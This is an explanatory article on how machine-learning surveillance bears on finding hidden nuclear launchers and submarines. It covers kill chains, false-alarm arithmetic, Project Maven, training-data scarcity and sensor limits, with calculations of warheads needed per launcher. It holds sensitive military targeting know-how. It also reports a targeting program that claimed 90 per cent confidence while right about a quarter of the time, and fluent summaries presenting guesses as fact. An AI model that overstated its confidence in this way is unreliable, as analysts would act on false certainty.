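# How AI-enabled surveillance bears on nuclear targeting and doctrine

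## Why nuclear retaliation depends on not being found

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. All of them rely, at least in part, on the threat to retaliate against an attacker, and that threat is credible only if some of their weapons would survive the attack. Most of the weapons meant to survive depend on the enemy not knowing where they are. Some travel on large trucks and others on submarines in the deep ocean.

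AI-enabled surveillance is the use of machine learning to search data from satellites, radars, radio receivers and underwater microphones for hidden weapons. Armed forces classify it as part of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and analysis of data on where an adversary's forces are and what they are doing. If it made hidden nuclear weapons much easier to find, states might build more of them or plan to fire them sooner.

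### First strike and second strike

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons. A second strike is retaliation by whatever survives. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, argued in the late 1950s in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence means "a capability to strike second". At the time, American nuclear forces consisted mainly of bombers on airfields that the Soviet Union could locate. A large arsenal that an enemy could destroy on the ground deters poorly, and may even invite attack. *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued in the debate that followed that the force must be able to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack. Unprotected missiles at fixed overseas bases would probably fail that standard.

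A counterforce attack targets an adversary's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, while a countervalue attack targets cities and industry. The choice between them affects how many weapons a state thinks it needs. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, American political scientists, point out in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) that a state which retaliates only against military targets must be able to absorb an enemy's strike and still destroy hundreds of hardened sites. Threatening a few cities requires far fewer weapons.

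A counterforce strike can aim either to disarm the adversary, leaving it unable to retaliate, or to limit damage by destroying enough of its forces to reduce the harm it could do. If an attacker destroys eight of an enemy's ten missiles, the remaining two could still destroy two cities. The strike has failed to disarm the enemy, but a planner who believed that war was coming anyway might consider it a success at limiting damage. Much of the disagreement over better surveillance arises because writers have different aims in mind.

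American strategists have argued about damage limitation from the start. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued for it in 1959 on the grounds that deterrence might fail through miscalculation, and that the ability to fight on could meaningfully reduce the scale of the disaster. A few years later Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, spent most of a year comparing every available means of limiting damage, from missile defences to fallout shelters. According to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack at lower cost. American policy then put more emphasis on a secure second strike.

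Kent's result depended on the size of the opponent's arsenal. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Fetter and Glaser (2005) accepted that the huge Cold War arsenals had made counterforce useless, but thought that against a small nuclear force, the benefits of planning for damage limitation might exceed the dangers under a narrow set of conditions. They also warned the United States against relying on its ability to limit damage to support a more assertive foreign policy, because this would raise the probability of nuclear war.

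Secure second strikes are supposed to produce what is usually called strategic stability. Definitions vary, but the core idea is that neither side expects to gain by striking first, even in a severe crisis. Many writers add that neither side should feel driven to enlarge its arsenal. Survivable weapons make both conditions easier to meet. Britain and France, for instance, have never tried to match Russia's numbers. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of the New START arms treaty, explains in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that the two countries sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences, and could do so because they expected those forces to survive.

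A state that learns to find its enemy's missiles may make itself less safe, because an enemy that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to launch them early.

### Ways to survive an attack

A weapon can survive by being hard to destroy, by being hard to find, or by leaving before the attack arrives.

Hardening means putting the weapon behind concrete, steel or rock. The standard example is the silo, a reinforced underground shaft that holds one long-range missile. Silos cannot move, and satellites photographed the world's silos long ago, so an attacker does not have to search for them and needs only enough accurate warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that one missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can threaten the missiles in up to ten silos.

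This is why states with silos usually plan to launch quickly. The United States and Russia keep their silo missiles ready to fire within minutes, so an attacker would risk hitting empty silos. Under launch on warning, a state fires after its sensors indicate an attack but before the attack lands. This doesn't require hiding the missiles, but it leaves leaders very little time to decide whether the warning is true. Kristensen and Korda, who compile the annual estimates of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put the number of warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles at 2,100 to 2,200, nearly all of them American or Russian.

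Bombers also survive by taking off before an attack reaches them. They are vulnerable on the ground, where Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025. Unlike missiles, bombers can turn back, so governments also use them to send signals in a crisis.

Mobile launchers and missile submarines depend on concealment for protection. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It is thin-skinned, and a nuclear explosion some distance away could wreck it, so it relies on moving and hiding. Russia can hide its launchers in forests, and Gottemoeller notes that Russia and China, as land powers, have looked for concealment above ground, while the United States looked for it under the sea. A missile submarine is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles and can stay submerged for months. It can hide in the ocean, but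 a government has more trouble getting orders to it than to a mobile launcher.

Having more launchers also helps a nuclear force survive. A summary of work by Lieber and Press from Harvard's Belfer Center lists redundancy, alongside hardening and concealment, as a core strategy of protection. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and the chances are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of ten launchers but less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying all of a hundred. However, the chances would not be independent if a new sensor or a broken code exposed many launchers at once, and a hundred launchers could then offer much less protection than this calculation implies.

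### The nine arsenals

The warhead figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Stockpile" covers all warheads available to the armed forces but excludes retired ones. "Deployed" covers those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column is greatly simplified.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Main means of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Mobile launchers and submarines; silos ready for quick launch |
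| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Submarines; silos ready for quick launch |
| China | 620 | 34 | Mobile launchers; silos, many of them new; submarines |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | 12 | Mobile launchers; separate warhead storage; a few submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | Nil or negligible | Mobile launchers; separate warhead storage |
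| Israel | 90 | Nil or negligible | Secrecy; dispersed missiles and aircraft; possibly submarines |
| North Korea | 60 | Nil or negligible | Mobile launchers; underground sites |

Worldwide, 9,745 warheads are in stockpiles and 4,012 are deployed, but neither figure measures how many would survive an attack. Britain, for example, has about 225 warheads, but only about 40 are at sea at any time, all on one submarine. After a surprise attack on its bases, Britain could retaliate only with that submarine, so finding it would matter more than any change in the size of the stockpile.

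The American and Russian figures have become harder to check. The New START treaty of 2010, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, ending the official declarations made under it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's build-up as key obstacles to an extension. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. President Trump turned the offer down, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'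 from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks. With less information from treaties, each side has to depend more on its own sensors.

### From sensor to strike

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker must complete a sequence of steps, often called a kill chain:

1. Find: notice that something of interest is at a certain place.
2. Identify: establish that it is a missile launcher, say, and not a timber lorry or an inflatable decoy.
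3. Track: keep its position up to date while it moves.
4. Strike: assign a weapon, deliver it, and have it arrive while the target is still within its destructive reach.
5. Assess: learn whether the target is gone or needs a second attack.

The target survives if any step before the last fails. If the first four steps each succeed nine times in ten, the whole sequence succeeds only about 66 per cent of the time. One excellent sensor therefore does not provide a disarming capability, and improving one step may achieve little while another remains weak.

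Five kinds of sensing supply most of the data:

- Optical sensors take pictures in reflected light, so they give familiar, detailed images but need daylight and a clear sky.
- Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and uses its own motion to combine the echoes into a detailed image, at night and through cloud.
- Moving-target radar (GMTI) picks out moving vehicles by the frequency shift in their echoes, and loses them when they stop.
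- Signals intelligence intercepts and locates radio and radar transmissions, which helps only when the target transmits.
- Acoustic sensors listen underwater for a submarine's machinery and propeller, or for the echo of a sound pulse that the searcher has sent out.

The supply of commercial satellite images has grown quickly. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), each French SPOT satellite of the late 1980s and early 1990s weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and could distinguish details of about 10 metres. Two of them could photograph a given place once a day. The American company Planet's SkySat satellites weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million each and can distinguish details of half a metre. Together, 21 of them photograph a given place six times a day on average. If those six looks are evenly spaced, the time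 between them, called the revisit gap, is four hours, in which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres. Planet intends to reach 30 looks a day, which would cut the gap to 48 minutes.

Human analysts could not study all these pictures in time, but machine learning can help. Its most direct use is in finding and identifying targets. A classifier, a program that assigns objects in sensor data to categories, can screen images for shapes that resemble launchers. To track a vehicle, software can estimate whether two sightings hours apart were of the same one and where it went next. To help assess an attack, it can compare images from before and after. Machine learning contributes less to the strike itself, since it can help match weapons to targets but does not shorten a ballistic missile's flight.

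The extent to which nuclear forces already use such tools is mostly secret. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into conventional forces and nuclear command systems to process more information faster. Kristensen and Korda are more cautious about nuclear command systems, reporting a general assumption that AI there is used for supporting tasks such as maintenance forecasting and training, but not for targeting or launch decisions. Both descriptions may be right, because a conventional ISR network can spot nuclear launchers without being part of a nuclear command system.

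### What states declare and what they plan

Whether a state would ever use such a capability against nuclear forces depends on its intentions, for which there are three unequal kinds of evidence. The first is declaratory policy, which is what a state says in public about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. A pledge of no first use, for instance, is a promise to use them only in reply to a nuclear attack. The second is employment plans, the secret instructions that assign weapons to targets. Leitenberg (2026) treats the Cold War's Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) as the American example. The third is force posture, which is how many weapons a state has, where they are and how quickly they could be fired.

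Outsiders can read a state's nuclear declarations and observe much of its posture, but they rarely see its plans and have to infer them from evidence that may conflict. China reaffirmed its no-first-use pledge in November 2025, while its new silos and early-warning satellites led foreign analysts to ask what it now plans. Declarations are easy to make, and a government can drop one in a crisis, so rival planners tend to give more weight to what its forces could do.

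States also have reasons to stay vague. A government that announced exactly what would trigger nuclear use would tell its enemies how far they could safely go. Vagueness leaves a leader free to decide when the time comes, and it can spare a government an argument with its allies or its own public. It also lets a small nuclear power hide how few of its weapons it expects to survive an attack. Britain stopped publishing its numbers of warheads and deployed missiles in 2021, France announced in March 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its stockpile, and Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

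An adversary may assume the worst about a rival's intentions, and surveillance worsens this problem because the same satellites serve several purposes. Fetter and Sankaran describe heavy American and Chinese investment in satellites to support conventional operations, and warn that these satellites could still make an adversary fear for its nuclear forces. A government could try to calm that fear by saying it had no plans to hunt for launchers, but the other side would have no way to verify this.

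## How machine learning turns sensor data into targets

An attacker can't use a satellite image until someone has identified which objects in it are missile launchers. Studies of counterforce often omit this step. Loss (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that when Lieber and Press analysed how the United States might find North Korea's launchers, they assumed that American forces would recognise every launcher their sensors captured. This simplified the analysis but left out recognition errors, whose rate matters as much as the number of satellites. Armed forces now want to use machine learning for this recognition.

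### From an image to a ranked list

In a hypothetical case, a launcher leaves its garrison before dawn, drives for an hour and parks at the edge of a forest. A radar satellite passes over while the launcher is on the road, a radio receiver picks up a short transmission, and an optical satellite photographs the forest after sunrise.

Sensors collect raw data, and software attaches a time and a map position to it. Collection can fail because cloud covers the forest or the radar is pointing at another district. Even when the data exists, the software may not have access to it. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), describes this in *Sensing the Threat* as a persistent problem at the agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American government. Different offices hold the relevant images at different levels of secrecy, and developers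 often cannot get the ones they need.

In the next step, detection, software searches each image for anything that might be a vehicle and draws a box around it. A 20-metre vehicle is about 40 pixels long in an image with half-metre resolution. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Planet's small Dove satellites image the whole Earth every day at four-metre resolution, at which the same vehicle is only five pixels long. That may be enough to detect an object but is hardly enough to identify it. Detectors also miss vehicles under trees and mistake sheds and shadows for vehicles.

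A classifier then gives each box a score for each category, such as launcher, bus or timber lorry. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a weight, which starts out random. During training, developers feed in large numbers of labelled images, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. The trained classifier reports every object whose launcher score passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

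Known bases are easier to monitor. Change detection compares a new image with earlier ones of the same place and marks the differences, such as an open garage door, fresh tyre tracks or six vehicles missing from a row. Snow and ordinary maintenance also cause differences, so many of the marks are false alarms. When a launcher has left, change detection shows that it is gone, but another sensor has to find where it went.

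Software can use months of such observations to estimate how often a unit exercises, which roads it takes and which clearings it prefers. Analysts can then point their sensors at those places first. But the estimates are based on peacetime routines, and crews may behave quite differently in a crisis. If they do, a search based on their old habits would concentrate on the wrong areas.

Fusion puts reports from different sensors on one map. If radar shows a long vehicle at the forest's edge, and ten minutes later a receiver locates a military transmitter within a few hundred metres of it, together they are much stronger evidence than either report alone. Establishing that both reports concern the same object is the hard part. Software can merge two vehicles into one track or split one vehicle into two tracks. It can also count a single report twice when one database has copied it from another,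 because the copy looks like independent confirmation.

The analyst receives a ranked list, with the most likely or most important objects at the top and images attached. The analyst can reject bad entries but may fail to do so. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to surrender their judgement to an automated system, especially in a crisis. Any errors in older records also carry over into the list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links an American strike on an Iranian school in 2026 to ageing target databases and underfunded human review.

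### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

American agencies had wanted to automate this work since the Cold War. Pierson writes that the target-recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s were so sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain that they strengthened the belief that only people could interpret complicated scenes. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, had a narrower task. Military drones were producing more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used neural networks to pick out the objects in it. The team sent its first product to the Middle East that December, for use with small ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Drone video is easier for software to interpret than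 satellite imagery, because a drone circling one site captures many views of the same vehicle, while a passing satellite may capture only one.

In June 2018 Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* revealed that the Pentagon also had several classified projects to anticipate nuclear missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The Trump administration had requested $83 million for one of them, more than three times the previous year's funding. The work included a pilot project on North Korea, and the military was already testing an early prototype of a system for tracking launchers. The software searched for patterns and anomalies in data including images from radar that can penetrate storms and foliage. According to budget documents, the Pentagon planned to extend the launcher programme beyond North Korea to China, Russia, Iran and terrorist groups,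 the rest of what it called the "4+1".

Some officials thought parts of the system could become viable in the early 2020s, but Reuters reported no detection rates. William Roberts, who ran AI work at the NGA, said its researchers had made progress in determining whether an image contained a target. He added that "We can't be wrong", whereas commercial developers could be content with being half right.

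Maven meanwhile grew from a video tool into the Maven Smart System, which combines most of the steps above in one program. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first experiment, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* reports that passing on targeting data took 12 hours at first. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command held licences. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, as Croxton (2026)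 reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. American forces also used it in the 2026 war against Iran. They struck more than 13,000 targets there in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports the best-known figure about the system: a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and is widely thought to have been the most efficient in American military history. The study drew on interviews with the corps and its contractors and on a visit to one of its exercises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the comparison and date the smaller team's work to 2022.

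The comparison therefore measures how many people a headquarters needs to process targets at a certain pace, but not how many of those targets the analysts identified correctly or how many real ones the software missed. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which is very different from searching for launchers whose crews are trying to hide them. Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. For a team of 20, that would allow 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. This speed would help against a launcher that is about to move, but wrong identifications would also reach the firing unit faster.

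### The arithmetic of false alarms

Launchers are so rare among the vehicles around them that even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false targets than real ones. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 10 million other vehicles, and a classifier wrongly reports 0.01 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. That produces 1,000 false targets. If the classifier also recognises 90 of the 100 launchers, analysts receive a list of 1,090 objects, of which about 8 per cent are real launchers. Yet the classifier has labelled about 99.99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, so overall accuracy is a very poor measure of its usefulness here.

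The number of false targets per launcher is the number of ordinary vehicles per launcher multiplied by the false-alarm rate. Fetter and Sankaran give a higher figure than the example, saying that a classifier with the same rate of 0.01 per cent could generate about 100 false targets for every true one. That implies a million ordinary vehicles for each launcher, or 100 million for a force of 100. A single search would rarely involve so many vehicles, but repeated searches could produce as many false alarms. If software screened the same 10 million vehicles ten times a day and misidentified different ones each time, it would produce 10,000 false alarms a day, or 100 per launcher.

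A second sensor can shorten the list. Suppose that radar checks every object on it, recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the ordinary vehicles. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the false targets fall from 1,000 to 10. The searcher also loses some launchers, because only 81 of the 100 pass both checks. An attacker trying to disarm the enemy would worry far more about the 19 missing launchers than about wasting weapons on 10 ordinary vehicles.

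The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated, but they are often related. Most of the vehicles that the first sensor mistook for launchers will be long and heavy with many wheels, and radar is likely to confuse them with launchers for much the same reason. Loss quotes the official American survey of the 1991 air war against Iraq, which mentions tanker trucks whose infrared and radar signatures were impossible to distinguish from those of mobile launchers. If one in five of the 1,000 false targets is such a look-alike, and the second sensor confirms all 200 of them along with 1 per cent of the other 800, 208 false targets remain. Running a second classifier on the same image may help even less. Fetter and Sankaran report that images designed to fool one neural network often fool networks that other developers built separately.

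Narrowing the search is another remedy. If intelligence shows that 60 of the launchers are near their bases, among only 100,000 other vehicles, one sensor searching those areas finds 54 of them, with about 10 false targets. It cannot find the other 40 launchers because they are outside the search area.

| Search | Launchers found, of 100 | False targets | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
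| One sensor, whole country | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two sensors, unrelated errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two sensors, 200 look-alikes fool both | 81 | 208 | 28% |
| One sensor, near known bases only | 54 | 10 | 84% |

Analysts can also check the list by eye. At two minutes per object, a team of 20 would need nearly two hours to check the 1,090 objects in the first row, and some of the launchers would have moved by then.

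### Too few pictures of launchers

These examples assume a very good classifier, and specialists disagree about whether anyone could build one for nuclear launchers. The debate began with a 2019 article by Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, which Loss developed in the longer paper on counterforce.

They worry most about the training data. Developers can obtain plenty of pictures of ordinary lorries but very few of an adversary's launchers. A program trained to be right as often as possible may then learn to report launchers rarely or never. In the example above, a program that never reported one would be right about 99.999 per cent of the time. Developers can create artificial pictures of launchers, but the program may then raise false alarms over real vehicles that resemble the artificial ones. Sharper images contain more irrelevant detail, which can make two pictures of the same vehicle less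 alike to the program. Loss also makes the more basic point that a launcher differs from a lorry in its purpose, which a picture shows only indirectly.

Developers can correct for the imbalance by penalizing the model thousands of times more during training for missing a launcher than for misreading a lorry. It is harder to make up for having only a few dozen pictures, perhaps all taken from the same angle.

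Loss also argues that nobody can validate such a system without using it for real, at the risk of nuclear escalation, but this seems too strong. A state can search for launchers every day in peacetime, without attacking any, and check the results against its other intelligence. However, it cannot rehearse the search under crisis conditions, when a frightened adversary sends out all its launchers.

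Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that armed forces would never rely on a classifier alone. Spies, aircraft and drones can supply both more training pictures and clues about where to search. Kallenborn cites unidentified drones over the base near Seattle that houses eight American missile submarines. An adversary could use such drones to photograph the submarines and note when one leaves, greatly reducing the area of ocean to search. Analysts can check the software's reports against other images, and commanders can send more sensors to look again. Kallenborn concedes that the software may fail to recognise a launcher, that checking takes time, and that AI is unlikely to threaten nuclear forces from day to day. But an attacker can wait for a favourable moment, so the system has to work well only once.

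The two sides are closer on the technology than this exchange suggests, and differ mostly over how good it has to be. Loss judges AI by whether it could make an attacker certain of destroying a whole arsenal, a standard that no other method of finding launchers has met either. Loss also accepts that AI might be "good enough" for leaders who believed a nuclear attack was imminent and wanted to limit the damage.

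Labelled pictures are still scarce. Pierson, writing in 2026, counts access to labelled data among the most persistent obstacles, and finds the problem worst where software has to identify targets precisely. Adversaries modify their equipment and change their camouflage, so developers constantly need new labels, including labels for objects that only look like the target.

### What tests have measured

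*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article by Patrick Tucker, reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. Developers had trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, and the program did well under those conditions. When they gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was about 25 per cent, although it estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data and saw no reason to abandon the research.

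The false confidence did more harm than the low accuracy. If a program is right a quarter of the time and its stated confidence matches, an analyst can still use its output as a weak clue. Fusion software that accepts a stated confidence of 90 per cent puts the odds at nine to one in favour of a missile, when the true odds are three to one against. That overstates the odds by a factor of 27, and the error carries into every later calculation.

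The test is now five years old and covered one experimental program. Developers can often repair this kind of failure once somebody notices it. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm perform worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that a nuclear war would leave time for such repairs. They cite the American Patriot missile defence system in 1991, which needed eleven software changes before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight.

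Neither Maven's 80 per cent nor the Air Force's 25 per cent can be used to estimate false alarms, because neither figure separates missed targets from false ones. Both also come from small, selected scenes with far less traffic than a whole country. The armed forces have since published little that would settle the matter, and recent evidence about military systems is mostly the judgement of people who work with them. Pierson considers computer vision mature for detecting change over wide areas and for following objects such as vehicles, ships and launchers over time. The paper argues for faster adoption, so it is likely to be somewhat optimistic. Crews of nuclear launchers take care to camouflage them, and a Ukrainian arms maker quoted by Air Force Times in 2026 said only that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

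Newer AI models have made the largest difference at the beginning and the end of the process. Language models can read patrol reports, intercepted messages and military chat, which older software could do little with, and can draft the report that a commander sees. Models that handle images and text together let an analyst search an archive by describing an object in words. According to press accounts of Maven, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to about 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. These figures, like the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, are rates of processing.

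The main gain for the classifier is that a model already trained on a wide range of general images needs fewer labelled examples to learn a new object. This eases the shortage of launcher pictures, though the model still needs a few good ones. Language models also introduce an error that earlier systems did not have. A fluent summary can present a guess as a fact, and an analyst who reads only the summary will not see that the guess rests on a few blurred pixels.

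## Tracking mobile missiles on land

A correct identification goes out of date once the launcher moves. A launcher travelling at speed v could be anywhere within an area of π(vt)² at a time t after a satellite detects it. At 40 kilometres an hour, that area is about 68 square kilometres after 7 minutes and 1,257 after 30. Doubling the time between satellite observations therefore quadruples the area to search.

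The launcher can also keep moving while the attacker reads the image, decides and fires. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Even if an attacker tracked a launcher continuously until firing, the launcher could be anywhere in those 1,257 square kilometres when the missile arrived 30 minutes later.

### Roads and hiding places

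A loaded launcher is too heavy for most open country, so it has to stay mostly on roads, which reduces the area an attacker must search. Li, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) how much this would help an attacker against the DF-31, then China's new road-mobile intercontinental missile. Li estimated from photographs that the launcher was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes with its missile. That is roughly the upper limit for ordinary Chinese roads.

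Li assumed that American forces knew each launcher's position when they fired, that their missiles took 14 minutes to arrive from submarines 4,000 kilometres away, and that the launchers drove the whole time. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could get about 9 kilometres away. China then had an average of 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, so a circle of that radius contained about 46 kilometres of road. A 100-kiloton warhead would wreck a launcher up to 2.9 kilometres away, covering nearly 6 kilometres of road, so eight warheads would cover every road in the circle. On a very dense road network, the attacker would have to cover the whole circle, which would take 16 warheads. These warhead counts fall to two and four at 20 kilometres an hour and rise to 40 and 80 at 90 kilometres an hour, though Li considered the higher speed technically challenging for such a vehicle.

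Li assumed a force of 20 launchers, and American submarines then carried 1,632 warheads of this type, so the United States could have used even 80 on each launcher. Li concluded that moving does not protect a small force unless the enemy loses track of it. The United States has fewer warheads to spare now. At 16 warheads per launcher, all 1,770 of its deployed warheads would cover about 110 launchers and leave none for other targets.

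Li's lethal radius also shows how quickly an old sighting loses its value. After allowing for overlap, each warhead covers about 16.5 square kilometres. If the launcher could be anywhere in the circle, the attacker would need the following:

| Time since last sighting | Distance at 40 km/h | Area | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 5 km | 68 km² | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 76 |
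| 48 minutes (average gap that Planet plans) | 32 km | 3,217 km² | 195 |
| 4 hours (Planet's average gap now) | 160 km | 80,425 km² | 4,900 |

The last number is larger than the entire American stockpile.

Terrain can narrow the search further. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that the Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, weighed more than 100 tons and could patrol only on certain roads and in certain areas. Analysts with good images of the land around a base could rule out much of it, and a launcher on a road through rough ground could only move forwards or back.

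Hiding places help a mobile launcher much more than roads help an attacker find it. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can drive only when no satellite is overhead and stay under cover the rest of the time. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* argues that even small gaps in coverage can ruin tracking. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour through ten separate 20-minute gaps can end up 130 kilometres from where it started, somewhere in an area of about 56,000 square kilometres. Finding the roads empty does not show the searcher which hiding place the launcher is in. An attacker who wants to disarm the enemy also has to know where every launcher is at the same moment. The proposal therefore expects that tracking would have to begin days or even weeks before an attack and continue in all weather.

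### What each sensor can see

Fetter and Sankaran estimate that optical satellites have the daylight and clear sky they need over land for about 30 per cent of all hours. An attacker who has to see several places at once has far fewer usable hours. They checked the hourly weather for 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. A launcher crew can also check the forecast and wait for cloud.

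Radar works through cloud, though heavy rain or snow can degrade the image. The main problem for radar satellites is distance. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) explains that the area a moving-target radar can search in a given time depends on its transmitter power multiplied by its antenna area, divided by the square of the distance to the ground. A radar 10,000 kilometres up would need 100 times the power or antenna area of one at 1,000 kilometres to search as quickly. Designers therefore tend to keep radar satellites low, but a low satellite passes over quickly. In the office's designs, a satellite had North Korea in view for about five minutes at a time.

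Synthetic aperture radar also covers less ground at higher resolution. The office calculated that nine satellites could image 606,000 square kilometres a day around North Korea at a resolution of one metre, but only 5,510, less than 1 per cent of that area, at ten centimetres. An analyst may need the sharper image to tell a launcher from a lorry.

Moving-target radar has different weaknesses. A satellite in low orbit moves over the ground at about 24,000 kilometres an hour, which shifts the frequency of the echo from the whole landscape, and software has to pick out the tiny extra shift that a truck adds. The radar also measures only motion towards or away from itself, so it loses a launcher that crosses its line of sight. Li calculated that a launcher driving in a straight line at 20 kilometres an hour would vanish for between 36 and 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time.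 The radar would find it again on an empty road, but at a busy junction several trucks might come out and the radar could not tell which was the launcher.

Buildings, hills and trees can also block the view. Li considered a launcher driving three metres from a row of three-storey buildings. A satellite on the far side of the buildings can detect the launcher with moving-target radar only while the satellite is between 51 and 70 degrees above the horizon. At lower angles the buildings block the view, and at higher angles the echo from the ground directly below overwhelms the radar. The usable range is about a quarter of the possible angles, and the satellite passes through it quickly. Trees on both sides of a road hide the launcher almost completely. However, a second satellite on the open side of the street would have a view clear of the buildings, so buildings offer less protection as constellations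 grow.

### How many radar satellites it would take

The Congressional Budget Office compared four satellite constellations. The largest, with 21 satellites carrying 40-square-metre antennas, would have cost $66 billion to $94 billion over 20 years, in 2007 dollars. It could have produced an image of a chosen spot in North Korea at one-metre resolution within about four minutes on average. In moving-target mode, it could have detected a vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour 43 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent if the signal processing worked as well as theory allows. Without ideal processing, it could have detected a vehicle travelling at 18 kilometres an hour at most 7 per cent of the time.

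The constellation would have done much worse at following a particular vehicle. With 40-square-metre antennas, the average track lasted between one and four minutes before the software lost the target or confused it with something else. The office assumed that each square kilometre held between 0.5 and 2 other objects whose radar returns resembled the target's. At that density, the area a launcher could reach in 7 minutes would contain between 34 and 137 of them. After 30 minutes, the number would rise to between 630 and 2,500, so false alarms would become a problem again after every gap in coverage.

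Today's software could probably track a vehicle for longer than these estimates suggest. The office's model had vehicles moving at random, and the office acknowledged that better programs could use vehicles' real patterns of movement and details of the radar echo to keep following the right one. Machine learning is well suited to this task, but it can't follow a launcher while no satellite is in view, which with 21 satellites would have been at least a third of the time.

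The office also estimated how many satellites it would take to find a launcher that had just fired a missile. An infrared satellite detects the launch, and the crew needs five minutes to pack up and leave. Confirming the launch and redirecting the radars leaves three or four minutes to find the launcher. Doing this 95 per cent of the time would take 35 to 50 satellites. A disarming strike is much harder, because the attacker has to find the launchers before they fire, when there is no hot exhaust to reveal their location.

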